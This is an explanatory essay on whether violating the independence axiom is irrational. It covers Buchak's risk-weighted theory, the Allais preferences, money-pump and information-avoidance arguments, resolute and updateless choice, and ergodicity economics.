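Thoma and Weisberg question whether Buchak's theory delivers the Allais preferences. The value it assigns to a gamble can change when we group outcomes. With r(p) = p², equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2 are worth 5/9. If we first replace the lower two outcomes with the value of an even chance between them, which is ¼, the gamble is worth only 4/9. Buchak therefore applies the theory only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the person cares about.

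Someone who wins a million dollars may still fall ill or lose it in a lawsuit, so the prize is not a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on 0, 1 or 2 for the three sums, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Gamble 1 is then worth 0.887 and gamble 2 0.900, so the person takes gamble 2. They still prefer gamble 4, at −0.073, to gamble 3, at −0.079. (The values can be negative because zero stands for the average life without a prize.) The Allais pattern disappears because none of the gambles now has a certain outcome.

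Making the person more cautious doesn't restore the Allais choices. Thoma and Weisberg tried r(p) = pˣ for values of x from 1 to 10 and found that, as x rises, gamble 3 becomes preferable to gamble 4 before gamble 1 becomes preferable to gamble 2. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the Allais choices return for x between about 2.05 and 2.9, but a spread that small implies near-certainty that misfortune won't cancel out the benefit of a million dollars. Thoma and Weisberg also consider these risk functions extreme. Even with x = 2, someone who values each dollar equally would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. They argue that because the Allais choices are common, an explanation shouldn't require people to be so unusually cautious.

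Buchak answers that the curves should be skewed instead of bell-shaped, because money mainly makes the worst lives less likely. A life with a million should have a high centre and a long tail of bad possibilities, and a life without it a low centre and a long tail of good ones. She also thinks $5 million is worth less than twice as much as $1 million to most people. If it is worth 1.3 times as much, these skewed curves restore the Allais preferences with r(p) = p² and a spread of up to 0.17. Life with the million then has a 0.3% chance of falling below the halfway mark of 0.5, which is small but not absurd. She admits that such models are speculative, since nobody knows how most people picture the prizes.

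Her other answer is that people should accept the thought experiment as stated. Someone who answers the trolley problem by offering to jump onto the tracks has not accepted the set-up, and neither has someone who worries that the million might ruin their life. The Allais choices reveal a way of reasoning about worst cases, and if that reasoning doesn't fit the real decision, people have merely misapplied it.

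This answer protects the theory's account of the idealised gambles but makes the theory less important in practice. Thoma and Weisberg report that Buchak herself accepts that, under plausible assumptions, her theory and expected utility recommend much the same choices once the outcomes are whole lives. They infer that a person who has to simplify a real decision would do better to use expected utility, because grouping the outcomes doesn't change its results. The objection is to the theory's usefulness and its support from the Allais choices, and it doesn't show that someone who follows the theory does worse by their own preferences.

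## Can someone who violates independence be led to pay for nothing?

A money pump would show that violating independence is self-defeating, because the violator would pay for something they could have kept for free. A series of simple swaps can exploit circular preferences. But a person who follows Buchak's theory ranks all gambles in one consistent order, so each swap takes them to something they like better and they never return to where they began. The pumps against independence therefore need the person to make one choice before a chance event and another after it.

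### Paying twice to move a switch

Yudkowsky (2008), in the LessWrong post *The Allais Paradox*, describes someone who prefers $24,000 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. Each option in the second pair is a 34% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, so these preferences violate independence. This pattern is called the common-ratio effect.

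At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die, and the game ends if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch determines the prize at 12:05. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The switch starts on A. Before noon, A gives a 34% chance of $24,000 and B a 33% chance of $27,000. The person prefers B, so they pay a penny to move the switch. If the game continues after the roll, A gives $24,000 for certain. The person now prefers A, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. They are then two cents poorer than if they had left the switch alone, or one cent poorer if the roll ends the game.

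This person chooses naively. Before noon, their favourite plan is to move the switch to B and leave it there, and they start on it without asking whether they will carry it out. Someone with the same preferences who looks ahead sees that they would move the switch back after the roll, so they don't pay the first penny. They end up with a 34% chance of $24,000, which they like less than a 33% chance of $27,000, but they haven't paid for anything.

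Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, holds that a money pump is convincing only if the person knows the whole arrangement in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show irrationality. Yudkowsky's chooser knows the arrangement but doesn't use that knowledge. The example is therefore a good argument against naive choice, but a person could start looking ahead without changing their preferences.

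The switch also does not catch everyone who violates independence. The person with r(p) = p² ranks the two pairs the same way, because squaring the chances of winning in the second pair shrinks both values by the same factor. They depart from expected utility in Allais's problem, where the shared outcome is $1 million, so a money pump against them has to use that problem.

### Paying to prevent an offer

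Sophisticated choosers predict their later choices and take them into account when choosing now. The usual method is backward induction, in which the chooser works out what they would do at the last choice, treats that as settled, and then does the same for the choice before it.

Suppose the person from the previous section, with u($0) = 0, u($1M) = 1, u($5M) = 2 and r(p) = p², is due to receive $1 million. An exploiter is about to spin a spinner. With chance 0.89, the person simply gets the million. With chance 0.11, the exploiter will offer to swap the million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and they can refuse. Before the spin, the exploiter also offers to cancel the swap offer for a fee that would lower their utility by 0.005.

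If the swap is offered, the person will accept it, because they value $1 million at 1 and the gamble at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. Before the spin, the plan to accept amounts to taking Allais's gamble 2, which has a 1% chance of paying nothing.

| Plan | Result | Value before the spin |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fee, refuse the swap | $1 million | 1 |
| Pay the fee | $1 million less the fee | 0.995 |
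| Keep the fee, accept the swap | Gamble 2 | 0.9901 |

They know they would not carry out the plan in the top row, so they choose between the other two and pay the fee to avoid being made an offer they could refuse. Yet the top-row plan would have left them richer wherever the spinner stopped. If they value every dollar of the first million equally, the fee is $5,000, and they would have paid anything up to $9,900.

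Foresight keeps people from losing money to Yudkowsky's switch, but it costs this person money. The difference is that paying the fee removes a later choice, whereas paying to move the switch leaves the person free to move it back. A naive chooser with the same preferences would plan to refuse the swap, so they would not pay the fee, and would then accept the swap if it were offered. They would lose no money to this exploiter, but they could lose some to a version of the switch that starts on the gamble. They would pay to move it to the sure million before the spin, and pay again to move it back if the 11% result came up.

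The same argument applies to milder violations of independence. The earlier scoring rule that satisfies betweenness ranks a sure $40 above a 70% chance of $100, but a 7% chance of $100 above a 10% chance of $40. Suppose someone who follows this rule has a 10% chance of getting a ticket with a 70% chance of winning $100, and will be allowed to swap the ticket for $40 if they get it. They know that they would swap, which would turn their 7% chance of $100 into a 10% chance of $40, which they rank lower. So they will pay a little to prevent the swap from being offered.

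### What the pump assumes

The person could avoid being exploited by never paying for anything. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one gamble to another would still prefer it if it were very slightly worse. The loss can be of anything the person cares about, not necessarily money, since someone who doesn't mind losing money isn't irrational to lose it.

Critics of backward induction ask why we should expect someone to choose rationally after an earlier irrational choice. This objection fails against the pump. Suppose it were rational to keep the fee. The person could then face the swap without having made any mistake, and we would have no special reason to doubt that they would choose rationally there. They would accept the swap, so keeping the fee would be worth only 0.9901, less than paying it. It is therefore not rational to keep the fee.

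The money pump also depends on separability, because a resolute chooser, who sticks to the original plan as McClennen recommends, could refuse both the fee and the swap.

A sophisticated chooser who accepts all this can still deny having paid for nothing. Before the spin, they expect to take the swap if they get the chance, and they would rather have $1 million less the fee than gamble 2. They pay the fee to protect themselves from a choice they now regard as bad, much as a gambler might pay to have a casino bar them.

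A gambler who pays to be kept out expects temptation to change what they want or make them act against it. The person with the squared risk function pays the fee even though they have the same ranking of gambles before and after the spin and act on it both times. They always prefer $1 million to $1 million less the fee, whatever the spinner shows, and only their own later choice prevents them from having the full million. The fee is therefore a loss by their own standard, as the main sense of a coherence condition requires, although this conclusion depends on separability.

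### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence without an exploiter or a fee. He imposed two requirements on how a person behaves in decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events in the order they arise.

The behaviour must be consistent in subtrees, which is called separability. At any point in a tree, the person must choose as they would if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole problem. The results of the behaviour must also depend only on which lotteries over final consequences the tree makes possible. If two trees make the same lotteries possible, the behaviour must lead to the same ones in both, even if choices and chance events come in a different order. These requirements rest on the idea that only consequences should guide choice, which Hammond calls consequentialism.

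Independence follows from comparing two trees. In the first, a chance event leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to C. By consistency in subtrees, the person takes A at that choice exactly when they would take A in a simple choice between them. In the second tree, they choose at once between the mixtures pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. The first tree makes the same two lotteries possible, so the person must end up with the same one in both trees. They therefore choose the mixture with A exactly when they would choose A over B.

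The requirements also exclude circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In a tree where they can take A or go on to choose between B and C, they never end up with C, because they would choose B over it. Likewise, they never end up with A if B is offered first, or with B if C is offered first. All three trees make A, B and C possible, so the result should be the same in each, but every possible result is ruled out in one of them. In general, behaviour that meets both requirements reveals a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If it also satisfies continuity, the behaviour maximises expected utility.

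Someone who violates independence must break one of the requirements but can choose which. The person with r(p) = p² chooses $1 million over gamble 2 when they must decide at once. If they decide after the spin and nobody offers to cancel the swap, they end up with gamble 2. They are consistent in subtrees, but the order of events affects what they get.

The proof is short because the two requirements together are very close to independence. One requires the person to choose after the chance event as if the C branch had never existed, and the other requires the earlier choice to match. Allais had already denied that the two choices must match, so his followers can accept the theorem as a precise statement of what they reject. The pump gives them a further reason to worry, because someone who lets the order of events matter can be led to pay for nothing.

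Hammond (2022), *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, reworks the argument of his 1988 article, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. It again covers every finite decision tree and its later parts, but starts from preferences rather than behaviour. According to a forum post that summarises the 1988 theorems, Hammond regards the newer paper as an advance on the earlier one.

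### A pump for all Allais preferences

The person who paid to cancel the swap preferred the 10/11 chance of $5 million to a sure million, but not everyone with Allais preferences does. Someone who prefers the sure million can be led to pay for nothing by a mirror-image pump built on gambles 3 and 4. Someone indifferent between the sure million and the 10/11 chance is vulnerable to neither pump.

Gustafsson (2020) closes this gap with a decision tree adapted from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. A fair coin toss determines which of Allais's pairs a person faces. On heads, they hold gamble 3 and can pay to swap it for gamble 4; on tails, they hold gamble 2 and can pay to swap it for gamble 1. If the price is low enough, anyone with Allais preferences will swap in both cases.

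Before the toss, refusing both swaps means an even chance of gamble 2 or gamble 3, which comes to a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. Accepting both means an even chance of gamble 1 or gamble 4, which comes to the same overall chances. The person therefore pays whichever way the coin lands, without changing their overall chances.

They do get something in each case. On heads, for example, gamble 4 can pay $5 million and gamble 3 can't. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson therefore adds an offer before the toss to cancel both swaps for half the price. Suppose that r(p) = p², and that the full price lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.006 and the half price by 0.003.

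| When | Option taken | Option refused |
|---|---|---|
| After heads | Gamble 4, less full price: 0.014 | Gamble 3: 0.0121 |
| After tails | Gamble 1, less full price: 0.994 | Gamble 2: 0.9901 |
| Before the toss | Cancel both swaps, less half price: 0.302 | Wait and swap either way: 0.299 |

Keeping the original gambles without paying would have been worth 0.305. A sophisticated chooser foresees that they would otherwise pay the full price later, so they pay half of it now. They end up with what they already had, minus that payment, in every state.

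This pump uses one more premise than the pump with the spinner. The person must prefer one gamble to another if each outcome of the second can be paired with an equally likely, better outcome of the first. Gustafsson argues that even a very cautious person should accept this, since the worse gamble is no safer in any respect. Buchak is committed to it, because her theory respects stochastic dominance. A regret theorist might object, because the premise pairs outcomes by probability and ignores which ones occur in the same state. Gustafsson applies the same tree to people who avoid bets whose odds they don't know, though it is less obvious which probabilities they should use.

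### The version of independence that expected utility needs

Gustafsson's 2020 article also works out how much each version of independence requires. It begins with Hammond's first tree, in which chance leads either to a choice between A and B or to C. Suppose someone prefers A to B but prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C. Before the chance event, they prefer the plan to take B, but when they reach the choice, they prefer A. Whichever plan they follow, they act against one of these preferences.

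The argument rests on two principles. The first is that, at any point they could reach, a rational person never follows a plan when they prefer the prospect of another plan open to them. The second is that rational preferences never force a person to break a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, even one that may never arise. Gustafsson suggests limiting both principles to cases with finitely many options, because with infinitely many an expected utility maximiser might have no best plan to follow.

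Nobody loses money in this argument, and a critic can reject its requirement that the same plan look best at both times. But its few principles are enough to exclude outright reversals. Stronger versions of independence need further premises.

| Version of independence | What it excludes | Further premises | Enough for expected utility, with the other axioms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | Preferring A to B, but the mixture with B to the mixture with A | None | No |
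| No reversal when the shared outcome changes | Allais preferences | Strict preferences have a margin; weak dominance | No |
| Jensen's strict-preference version | Also being indifferent between the mixtures, or unable to compare them, while preferring A to B | Margin; strong dominance; completeness; transitivity | Yes |
| Two-way version | Also preferring one mixture while indifferent between A and B | Same as for Jensen's version | Yes |

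Weak dominance, the premise from the coin-toss pump, covers cases where every outcome gets better. Strong dominance covers cases where only some outcomes get better and the rest are no worse.

Gustafsson invented Cancelling Utility Theory to show that a ban on reversals is too weak to imply expected utility. The theory classes outcomes as good, neutral or cancelling. A gamble's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. The theory's ranking of gambles is complete, transitive and continuous. It never reverses a preference when both gambles are mixed with the same third gamble, and it excludes the Allais pattern.

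Yet the theory violates Jensen's version. It ranks a good outcome (value 1) above a neutral one (value 0). Suppose each is mixed, at equal odds, with a bad outcome (value −1). The first mixture is worth ½ − ½ = 0. The second would be worth −½, which the theory counts as 0. The person therefore prefers the good outcome to the neutral one but is indifferent between the mixtures, whereas an expected utility maximiser with that preference would also prefer the first mixture.

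Gustafsson calls the theory implausible and uses it only to show the gap in the logic. Strong dominance excludes the theory, because someone who followed it wouldn't mind replacing the good outcome in the first mixture with a neutral one, even though they would give up a half chance of something they want.

With strong dominance, Gustafsson can turn a tie into a reversal. Suppose a person prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixture with A and the mixture with B. Let A⁻ be a slightly worse version of A that they still prefer to B. By strong dominance, they prefer the mixture with A to the mixture with A⁻. By transitivity, they also prefer the mixture with B to the mixture with A⁻. Since they prefer A⁻ to B, this is a reversal, and the argument against reversals applies.

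Someone who can't compare the two mixtures can't be exploited this way, so the argument also needs completeness. In 2020 Gustafsson doubted that an argument from sequences of choices could establish completeness, but his 2022 book gives a money-pump argument for it. The possibility of exploitation therefore directly supports a weak form of independence, while the form in VNM's theorem is only as well supported as completeness, transitivity and strong dominance.

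This gap does little to help anyone defending the Allais choices. The condition that excludes those choices is also too weak to yield expected utility, but the argument for it doesn't depend on completeness or transitivity.

### Avoiding free information

Free and accurate information can also make the sophisticated chooser worse off. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² is choosing between a sure million and gamble 2, and can first find out whether the draw has fallen in the 89% column, where both pay $1 million. If they decline the information, they take the sure million, worth 1. If they accept it and learn that the draw fell elsewhere, they will prefer the 10/11 chance of $5 million. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing gamble 2, worth 0.9901, so they decline.

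Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that, given completeness, transitivity and continuity, anyone who violates independence will strictly prefer to decline free information in some situation. Wakker writes only of declining, but if the preference is strong enough to outweigh a small fee, the person will also pay that fee to avoid the information.

An expected utility maximiser never has this problem. They could always ignore the news and choose as they would have chosen without it. Their expected utility before the news is the average of their expected utilities after each possible report, so choosing the best option after each report can't lower that average.

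Wakker considers several objections. One is that people often have good reasons to avoid information, such as fear of bad news, the effort of taking it in or a wish to avoid responsibility. He replies that a model should include these reasons explicitly, and that his argument concerns information that changes only the person's probabilities. Another objection is that he has assumed dynamic consistency, the condition that people don't make plans they know they will abandon. He says that assuming this would have left his argument with no force, since the condition is more or less equivalent to independence. But he assumes only that the person will later choose what they prefer at that time, and can foresee doing so.

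Wakker is less confident in answering the charge that his argument is circular. Whenever someone violates independence, a defender of the axiom could claim that the information must have changed something else that mattered to them. Wakker allows that readers may take his article more as a proposal about how to set up decision theory than as an argument for independence. The same worry arose over disappointment, but it doesn't affect the person in the example, who cares only about the money and still declines.

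Buchak accepts that her theory permits people to avoid evidence and argues that this can be rational. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she points out that evidence can mislead, and she argues that looking for more of it can be a bad idea when the gains from evidence that doesn't mislead don't make up for this risk.

For example, suppose a person with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally has $80. They can exchange it for a bet that pays $100 if a certain theory is true and nothing if it is false. They think the theory is 70% likely to be true, so they value the bet at $49 and keep the $80. A free test is equally likely to come out positive, which would raise the theory's probability to 90%, or negative, which would lower it to 50%. After a positive result, they would value the bet at $81 and take it.

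Before the test, this gives them a 45% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $80 and a 5% chance that the test misleads them and they get nothing. They value the prospect at 0.95² × 80 + 0.45² × 20, or $76.25, so they would rather keep the $80 than take the test. Someone who went by the average payoff would value it at $85 and want to take the test.

The person's caution doesn't seem foolish, since the test does expose them to a 5% risk of losing everything. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when judged by the accuracy of a person's beliefs. They present this as a conflict between two natural ideas, that such caution is rational and that an ideal inquirer has no reason to avoid evidence, so their argument could also count against Buchak's theory.

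Her reply explains why the person turns down the test, but they can still be led to pay for nothing. They would pay up to $3.75 to avoid learning the result, although they could learn it for free and keep the $80 whatever it was. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats a negative price for information, like a money pump, as a clear case of a dominated strategy. To defend the payment, a follower of Buchak must say that learning the result and then doing nothing is not a real option for someone who knows they would bet.

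## Does keeping to a plan remove the exploitation?

The person who paid $5,000 to have the swap offer cancelled could have avoided this needless payment by following McClennen and choosing resolutely. They would have planned to refuse the swap and then refused it. They would still violate independence, because they would still choose gambles 1 and 4 in Allais's problem.

If a person ranks whole plans by Buchak's rule, or by any other rule that respects statewise dominance, and then does what they planned, they never pay for something they could have kept for free. For any plan that includes such a payment, another plan without it gives a better result in every state, so the rule ranks that plan higher.

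In return, they give up separability. When the swap comes, they refuse a gamble they would accept if they faced the same choice with no spinner beforehand. On McClennen's view, the money pump shows only that a person can't safely combine separability with this attitude to risk, and they may drop either one.

### An agreement between successive selves

McClennen describes an agent's resoluteness as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Jean-Yves Jaffray, who quotes this in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, asks why the later selves should cooperate. If they are separate players who each follow their own preferences, the game-theoretic recommendation is sophisticated choice. But successive selves share many interests and can't hide their intentions from one another, so Jaffray thinks they may cooperate more easily than strangers.

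Jaffray also considers a weaker agreement, in which each self promises only to take a step that belongs to at least one undominated plan. In the spinner example, this rules out paying the fee, because not paying and refusing the swap is better in every state. It doesn't rule out the swap, since a 10/11 chance of $5 million might pay more than $1 million. The person therefore doesn't pay the fee, accepts the swap if it comes, and in effect takes gamble 2. They have avoided paying for nothing, but before the spin they would rather have paid the fee than taken gamble 2. Jaffray shows that in more complicated trees this weaker agreement can even lead to a dominated plan. To get the result they most want, the person has to restrict their later choices further.

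Full resoluteness can also require too much computation. Suppose someone will receive one of 20 reports and then make a yes-or-no choice. An expected utility maximiser can settle the choice for each report separately, which takes 20 comparisons. Someone who violates independence may have to rank more than a million complete plans, because the best choice after one report can depend on the choices planned for the others. Jaffray proposes ways to reduce this practical difficulty, but nobody could plan a whole life by ranking complete plans.

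### Acting against a preference or changing it

The resolute person refuses the swap when it is offered. Gustafsson asks what they prefer at that moment. If they still prefer the gamble, they are acting against their own preference. If they now prefer the million, they have changed their preferences to escape the pump, which doesn't defend the preferences they started with.

On the first possibility, a resolute chooser can say that following the plan served their ends better than having no plan would have. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason only before the spin. After the spin, accepting the swap no longer amounts to taking gamble 2, and it gets them something they prefer to the million. If their preferences already take account of everything they care about, including any value they place on keeping their word, nothing else seems to justify refusing.

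Still, refusing the swap is a different kind of failure from paying the fee. Paying the fee leaves the person poorer in every state, while refusing the swap leaves them better off if the gamble would have lost. Refusing is worse by their preference at that moment but better by the one they had when they made the plan. To call refusing self-defeating, we have to explain why the later preference should decide. Gustafsson answers that it should because a person acts in the present, for the ends they have then.

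On the second possibility, Gustafsson writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Preferences that people must abandon to avoid exploitation seem irrational. He adds that changing one's preferences is an act, so the decision tree should include it as an option, and an exploiter can attach a penalty to it. If a change of preference lowered the utility of every outcome by 0.007, the plan to change and refuse the swap would be worth 0.993, and the person would pay the fee instead. The same applies to binding oneself physically, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast.

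Gustafsson's verdict on the second possibility seems too quick, because the resolute person hasn't adopted preferences that satisfy independence. They would still choose gambles 1 and 4, and if someone offered them the million or the 10/11 chance tomorrow, with no spinner involved, they would still take the chance. They prefer the million only when they reach the choice through this spinner. That looks more like a single, more complicated preference that depends on what might have happened than a change of mind.

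Gustafsson rejects both a concern for carrying out plans and a concern not to be exploited as reasons to keep to the plan. He argues that having adopted a plan isn't in itself a reason to follow it after the original reasons have gone. He thinks a wish not to have been exploited gives weight to a sunk cost, since the chance to keep the item for free has passed. The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people should always ignore sunk costs. But a preference can depend on what might have happened without involving either concern, and Machina offers a different basis for it.

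### Risks that have passed

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, proposed that branches that did not occur should still affect a person's preferences. Suppose a chance event has led, with probability p, to a choice between A and B, and would otherwise have led to C. The person compares pA + (1 − p)C with pB + (1 − p)C, as they would have at the start, rather than comparing A with B alone, and chooses accordingly.

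The table applies this to the person with r(p) = p², who may swap a million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

| How the choice arose | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier chance event | 1 | 1.65 | Accept |
| 11% chance of facing it, otherwise $1 million | 1 | 0.9901 | Refuse |
| 11% chance of facing it, otherwise nothing | 0.0121 | 0.02 | Accept |

In the middle row, the person refuses the swap because they prefer to refuse it, so they don't act against a preference. They haven't changed their preferences either, since they ranked whole gambles this way from the start. Machina's proposal therefore avoids both sides of Gustafsson's dilemma and leads to the same behaviour as resolute choice. But we have to ask why the 89% branch should matter once it can no longer happen.

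Machina's best-known case is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either of them outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin asks for another toss. If the mother considers only what can still happen, she faces the same choice as before and again prefers a toss. The same reasoning would apply after every toss, so neither child would ever get the treat. She sensibly refuses, because Benjamin has already had his chance.

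Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational, but he counts the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome, as Fallenstein did for the parent with one car. She can then refuse even if she considers only what lies ahead. So her case doesn't show that past risks should matter to Ana, who cares about neither the disappointment nor the history once a draw is over.

Machina offers a more general reason. He holds that a risk someone bore, but that did not come about, is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. Similarly, a dinner that is over can still affect which dessert a person wants. However, dinner leaves the person full. Ana gets no money from the 89% branch, has no memory of it that bothers her, and owes nobody anything because of it. If having faced that risk is still a reason for her to choose differently, it must be a reason that makes no difference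 to her circumstances or feelings.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest what that reason might be. They argue that people may rationally value chances for their own sake, and that an increase in someone's chance may matter less when that chance is already high. Suppose a chance p of getting the treat is worth √p to each child. Giving the treat to Abigail is worth 1 + 0, and tossing a coin is worth about 0.71 + 0.71, so the toss is better. After Abigail wins, a second toss would again look better than letting her keep the treat if the mother counted only present chances. Her refusal to toss again makes sense only if the chance Benjamin has already had still counts.

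A defence based on the value of chances therefore has to give something up too. Bradley and Stefánsson identify two assumptions, separability and Reduction, behind the charge that violators can't keep to their plans. Applied to plans, Reduction requires a plan to rank exactly where its one-stage equivalent does. They argue that a reasonable concern for chances can justify violating both assumptions. That is plausible when two people each have a claim to a fair chance. A single person choosing for herself has nobody to be fair to, so the argument supports the Allais choices less than it supports the mother's.

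### From independence to separability

A participant in the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom* objected that dropping separability is also a way of "leaving money on the table", because the chooser passes up something they would rather have. The participant thought it would be odd to worry about losing money to a money pump but not about this. Someone who follows Machina can answer that they pass up nothing they would rather have, since they prefer to refuse. The participant would then have to show that the preference for refusing is a mistake, and that is a claim about what should matter when choosing.

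So the dispute is now about separability, which the money pump can't settle by itself. A person who violates independence can escape the pump by taking past possibilities into account, but must then accept that two people with the same money, feelings and options may have reason to choose differently because of events that never happened.

The move makes the dispute clearer, because separability is easier to assess directly than independence. Most decisions seem to respect it. A doctor choosing a treatment for a broken arm wouldn't ask how likely the patient had been to break a leg instead. Critics of independence can agree about such cases and say that the exceptions are large, rare risks. They then have to explain which past risks count and for how long, because an enormous number of things might have happened in any person's life.

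### Choosing a policy before any news

One answer is that all of them count, from the beginning. Participants in LessWrong discussions in 2009 developed updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks a complete policy, covering what to do after every possible observation, from the standpoint it had before it learned anything. Resolute choice requires someone to have made a plan and kept it, whereas an updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand, even if it never actually considered the matter in advance.

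In a December 2022 comment on the post *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant drew a conclusion about independence from this. He wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". His example was an essay by Yudkowsky, in which a person sees how a coin has landed and then considers only the remaining 90% chance of $5 million. Garrabrant argued that agents that still endorse their way of deciding after reflecting on it don't stop caring about those other worlds. In later replies he explained that an updateless agent needs only a ranking of lotteries. Each policy leads to a lottery, and the agent picks the policy whose lottery it ranks highest, whether or not the ranking satisfies independence.

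The usual argument for updatelessness is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for $50. On tails, it gives you $1 million, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays.

This is a good reason to choose policies in advance, but not to violate independence. The policy of paying offers an even chance of losing $50 or gaining $1 million, while the policy of refusing offers nothing either way, so an expected utility maximiser who chose between policies would pay. This is consistent with independence, even though paying is worse than refusing by itself and better once we mix in the tails branch. Independence applies only when the two mixtures share a component, and here the tails branch pays $1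 million under one policy and nothing under the other. In the money pump, the 89% branch pays $1 million whatever the person does. Someone could accept that the mugging is a reason to choose policies in advance and still think that a branch unaffected by their choice shouldn't influence it.

Garrabrant therefore needs an example in which the other branch stays fixed, and he gives this one. Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which would be much better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for Alice. They decide to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't. Because Bob would do so well in California, they think Alice should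 have her way if there is no offer.

One rule that gives this result multiplies Alice's expected utility by Bob's:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

California is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. As a couple, they prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer a chance of California with Atlanta as the fallback to the same chance with Boston as the fallback, which violates independence. Suppose the California offer doesn't come, and someone lets them switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They decline because they are happy to carry out a policy that was fair to both of them.

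The example is persuasive partly because it involves two people. Alice agreed to move to California, which she likes less than Atlanta, and Bob agreed to Atlanta in return. When the offer falls through, Bob has a reason to keep his side of the bargain that has nothing to do with risk, and a defender of independence could include the broken promise among the outcomes. Garrabrant thinks that one person may treat their own competing desires in the same way. But it is less clear that someone's love of the sea can owe anything to their love of the mountains. Ana's case doesn't involve two parties, because she just dislikes risk.

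Counting every branch from the start also threatens the attitude to risk that critics wanted to protect. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally would take a sure $40 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing, because they value the toss at $25. Suppose they regard this choice as arising in only 1% of the ways their life could have gone. Half of the other ways would have left them better off than winning the $100, and half worse off than getting nothing. Within the whole policy, the $40 adds 40 cents to the value and the toss adds almost 50 cents, so they take the toss. These are almost the same values that an expected utility maximiser who values every dollar equally would assign, which are 40 and 50 cents.

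This happens because a small part of a very large gamble changes the probabilities only slightly, and the curve r(p) is nearly straight over a small range. The result depends on what else might have happened, and the earlier spinner made the person more cautious. But if outcomes are spread widely on both sides, an agent that violates independence when choosing a policy for its whole life would make most of its small decisions much as expected utility theory recommends.

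### Growth over time

*On The Independence Axiom* also defends violations of the axiom through ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. It starts from the idea that averaging over many people can mislead one person who bets repeatedly. Suppose you start with $100 and bet all your wealth on each of 100 coin tosses, where heads raises it by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. Your expected wealth grows by 5% a toss, to more than $13,000. But one win and one loss multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so 50 of each leave you with about 52 cents. The average is high only because a few extremely lucky runs pay enormous sums.

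In ergodicity economics, an agent should maximise the growth rate of its wealth over a single long run. When gains and losses multiply wealth, as they do here, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The agent should then stake a quarter of its money each time, which leaves it with about $186 after 50 wins and 50 losses. When gains and losses add up instead, it should maximise expected wealth. The post argues that the agent violates independence because the right measure changes with the process. It also argues that nobody can exploit the agent, because it optimises the whole course of its wealth and sticks to the resulting strategy, which would make it a resolute chooser.

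A commenter replied that someone with a fixed utility function, the logarithm of final wealth, would make the same bets. That person satisfies independence by construction. They always value wealth the same way, but their bets change with the process because the same bet leads to different final wealth. Kendiukhov answered that the two approaches favour different bets when gains are additive. With $100, an even chance of winning $60 or losing $50 raises average wealth, so someone following ergodicity economics would accept it, while a log maximiser would refuse. The commenter responded that log utility is nearly linear for bets that are small relative to wealth, and that for large ones the log maximiser is wiser, because the wealth of someone who ignores the danger of ruin won't keep growing for long.

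Even if the theories disagree, a disagreement with log utility doesn't by itself violate independence. Kendiukhov argues that a violation arises because the shared component can determine which measure applies. Suppose heads leads to some process C, and tails to a choice between keeping $100 and taking the bet just described. If C multiplies wealth, the agent uses logarithms for the whole prospect and keeps the $100. If C adds to wealth, the agent uses dollars and takes the bet. That would violate independence. But when C multiplies wealth, the prospect multiplies wealth on heads and adds to it on tails, and another commenter argued that no single measure suits both kinds of process. If so, the theory can't rank the options, and it violates completeness rather than independence.

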